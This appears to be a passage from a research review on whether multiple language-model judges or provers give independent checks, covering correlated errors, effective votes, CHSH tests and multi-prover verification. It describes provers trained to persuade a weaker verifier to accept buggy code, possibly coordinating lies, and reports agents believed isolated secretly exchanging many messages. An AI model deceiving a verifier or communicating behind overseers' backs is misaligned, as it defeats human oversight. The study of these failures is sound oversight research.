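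Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would make matching errors more often than the random baseline. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture raised the rate of matching errors by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 points, after allowing for accuracy and size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models using a different measure of similarity.

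Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent witnesses. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked any wrong answer it shared with them as correct.

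A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Up to 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong.

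*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. Treating their votes as independent would make the margin of error about 1.7 times too small. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, belonging to the same family raised the correlation by 0.19, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent votes.

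Identical copies that answer without random sampling have a correlation of 1, so under the formula any number of them equals one vote. Random sampling lowers the correlation, but perhaps not by much. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and others that a single model's outputs on a task vary little, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness does not fix this. Mixing models is therefore better than copying one, but a mixed panel of ten is still worth far less than ten independent witnesses.

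### Two provers questioned by a weaker model

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, came closest to running a multi-prover proof with language models. In their two-prover design, the verifier questions each prover separately, and neither prover sees the other's conversation. As in the classical model, the provers may agree beforehand on a joint strategy and a shared random signal. However, the verifier is a neural network that learns what to ask, so the soundness theorems for fixed protocols do not apply to it.

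The main task was to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. The researchers used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a copy of that solution in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had inserted a subtle bug. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024, was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations that had earned a reward.

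The training rewarded provers for cheating when the program was wrong. The single prover was instructed to keep persuading the verifier to accept the program, whether or not it was correct, and was promised a reward if it succeeded. Each prover in the two-prover version had the same objective.

On new problems, the one-prover and two-prover designs both improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier working alone, more than debate did. The two-prover design did best on the hardest cases, where the verifier gave the wrong verdict in all ten attempts. But the ranking depended on the training method. The verifiers in debates had learned to reject almost everything, partly because it is easier to argue that one line has a bug than that no line does. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training greatly improved debate on the hardest cases, and also made the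 verifier working alone much more accurate.

These results do not show how much isolation contributed. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test two cooperating provers who could read each other's conversations, and the single prover matched the two isolated ones on average accuracy. They also did not report whether the two provers had learned to coordinate their lies, which is the case soundness has to cover.

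Their transcripts also suggest how isolation could fail in ordinary use. In one debate, the verifier asked the first prover a question that mentioned an explanation the second had given. This is harmless in a debate, but in a proof with cooperating provers the verifier would be passing information between them. A verifier that writes its own questions needs a rule against this, whereas Babai and colleagues' verifier chooses its questions by a fixed procedure.

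In a second task, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices had the same structure. With one prover, the verifier learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, but with two it did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that with one prover there is a simple solution, in which the verifier picks a vertex in one graph and asks for its counterpart in the other. This solution is harder to learn with more provers. In theory, a verifier can check more with two provers than with one, but a verifier that has to learn its strategy may not learn to use the second prover.

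### Bell tests on language models

Two groups have reported that language models reached values of *S*, the CHSH quantity, above the classical limit of 2, but neither result shows that isolated copies can exceed it.

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose the best example of "The Animal Acts" from four phrases, each pairing an animal with a sound. The animals were either a horse and a bear or a tiger and a cat, and the sounds were either growling and whinnying or snorting and meowing, which gave four versions of the question. They treated the choice of animal as Alice's answer and the choice of sound as Bob's. In a guided conversation, both models reached *S* = 4. Over 81 repetitions, ChatGPT scored 2.25 with a prompt that encouraged imaginative answers and 3.09 without it, while Gemini scored 2.12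 and 4. In an earlier experiment, 81 people scored 2.42.

In all these tests, one model chose the whole phrase in a single context, so Alice and Bob were one player who knew both questions. Such a player can always reach 4. The choice of animal also depended on which sounds were available. Without the instruction to be imaginative, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 78% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 4% of the time when they were snorting and meowing. The no-signalling condition requires these two percentages to be equal.

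Aerts and colleagues conclude that no single classical probability distribution covers all four versions of the test, but they do not claim that separated players gave these answers. Their conclusion is correct, though the change in the tiger's share is enough to show it. A simple explanation for that change is that people associate meowing with cats. In a comment on their paper, Sienicki (2026) adds that a score of 4 is higher than quantum theory allows, so it cannot be a sign of stronger quantum entanglement. Sienicki says a proper test would need isolated instances for Alice and Bob, questions drawn at random from outside the model, repeated trials under controlled conditions and estimates of uncertainty.

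In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues used separate instances. In each trial, four agents with different personas, such as a surgeon or a bus driver, read a sentence containing two ambiguous words and decided what each word meant. *S* measures how well the agents' interpretations match. Eight runs gave values from 1.2 to 2.8, with both extremes coming from runs of only five trials. The longest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. The researchers caution that a value above 2 may come from direct influences between settings.

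Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026), in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, extended the test to 32 models and about 32,700 trials. *S* exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 test configurations (36%) and reached 4.0 in some. They take this as evidence that a text has no fixed meaning before someone interprets it.

If the four instances were isolated and ran on ordinary computers, their true value of *S* could not exceed 2, so the excess needs another explanation. One possibility lies in the calculation. Suppose each instance's interpretation in a trial reduces to a single number, +1 or −1. Call the four numbers *a*, *a'*, *b* and *b'*. Then

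$$ab-ab'+a'b+a'b'=a(b-b')+a'(b+b')=\pm2$$

because one of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. If all four averages in *S* use the same complete trials, *S* cannot exceed 2 whatever produced the answers, including entangled particles. A higher value would then have to come from averaging over different sets of trials or from some other feature of the calculation.

If the averages did come from separate trials, chance alone could explain the result, because the 2026 study ran only ten trials per configuration. Classical players of the CHSH game can win three quarters of the time on every question pair by picking one of their best strategies at random in each round. Their true score is then exactly 2, but an estimate from ten rounds per pair is noisy and comes out above 2 about 44% of the time. The reported 36% is therefore no evidence against the classical limit.

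### Isolation in practice

Copies must also actually be isolated, and experimenters can be wrong about whether they are. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A verifier that treated those agents as separate provers would in effect have been questioning a single prover.

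### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have used the CHSH game, with fresh random questions and enough rounds for a reliable score, to check whether copies of a language model are isolated. A harder test would be to train two isolated copies together to pass false claims through a fixed multi-prover protocol, then compare their success rate with the protocol's proven limit and with the success rate of copies that can communicate.

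The studies of voting do not show how much more often randomly sampled copies of one model err together than different models of equal accuracy do on the same questions, since Kim and colleagues compared pairs of different models. There also seems to be no measurement of how many bits supposedly isolated copies typically exchange, which a verifier would need to know to decide how many repetitions can offset the leak.
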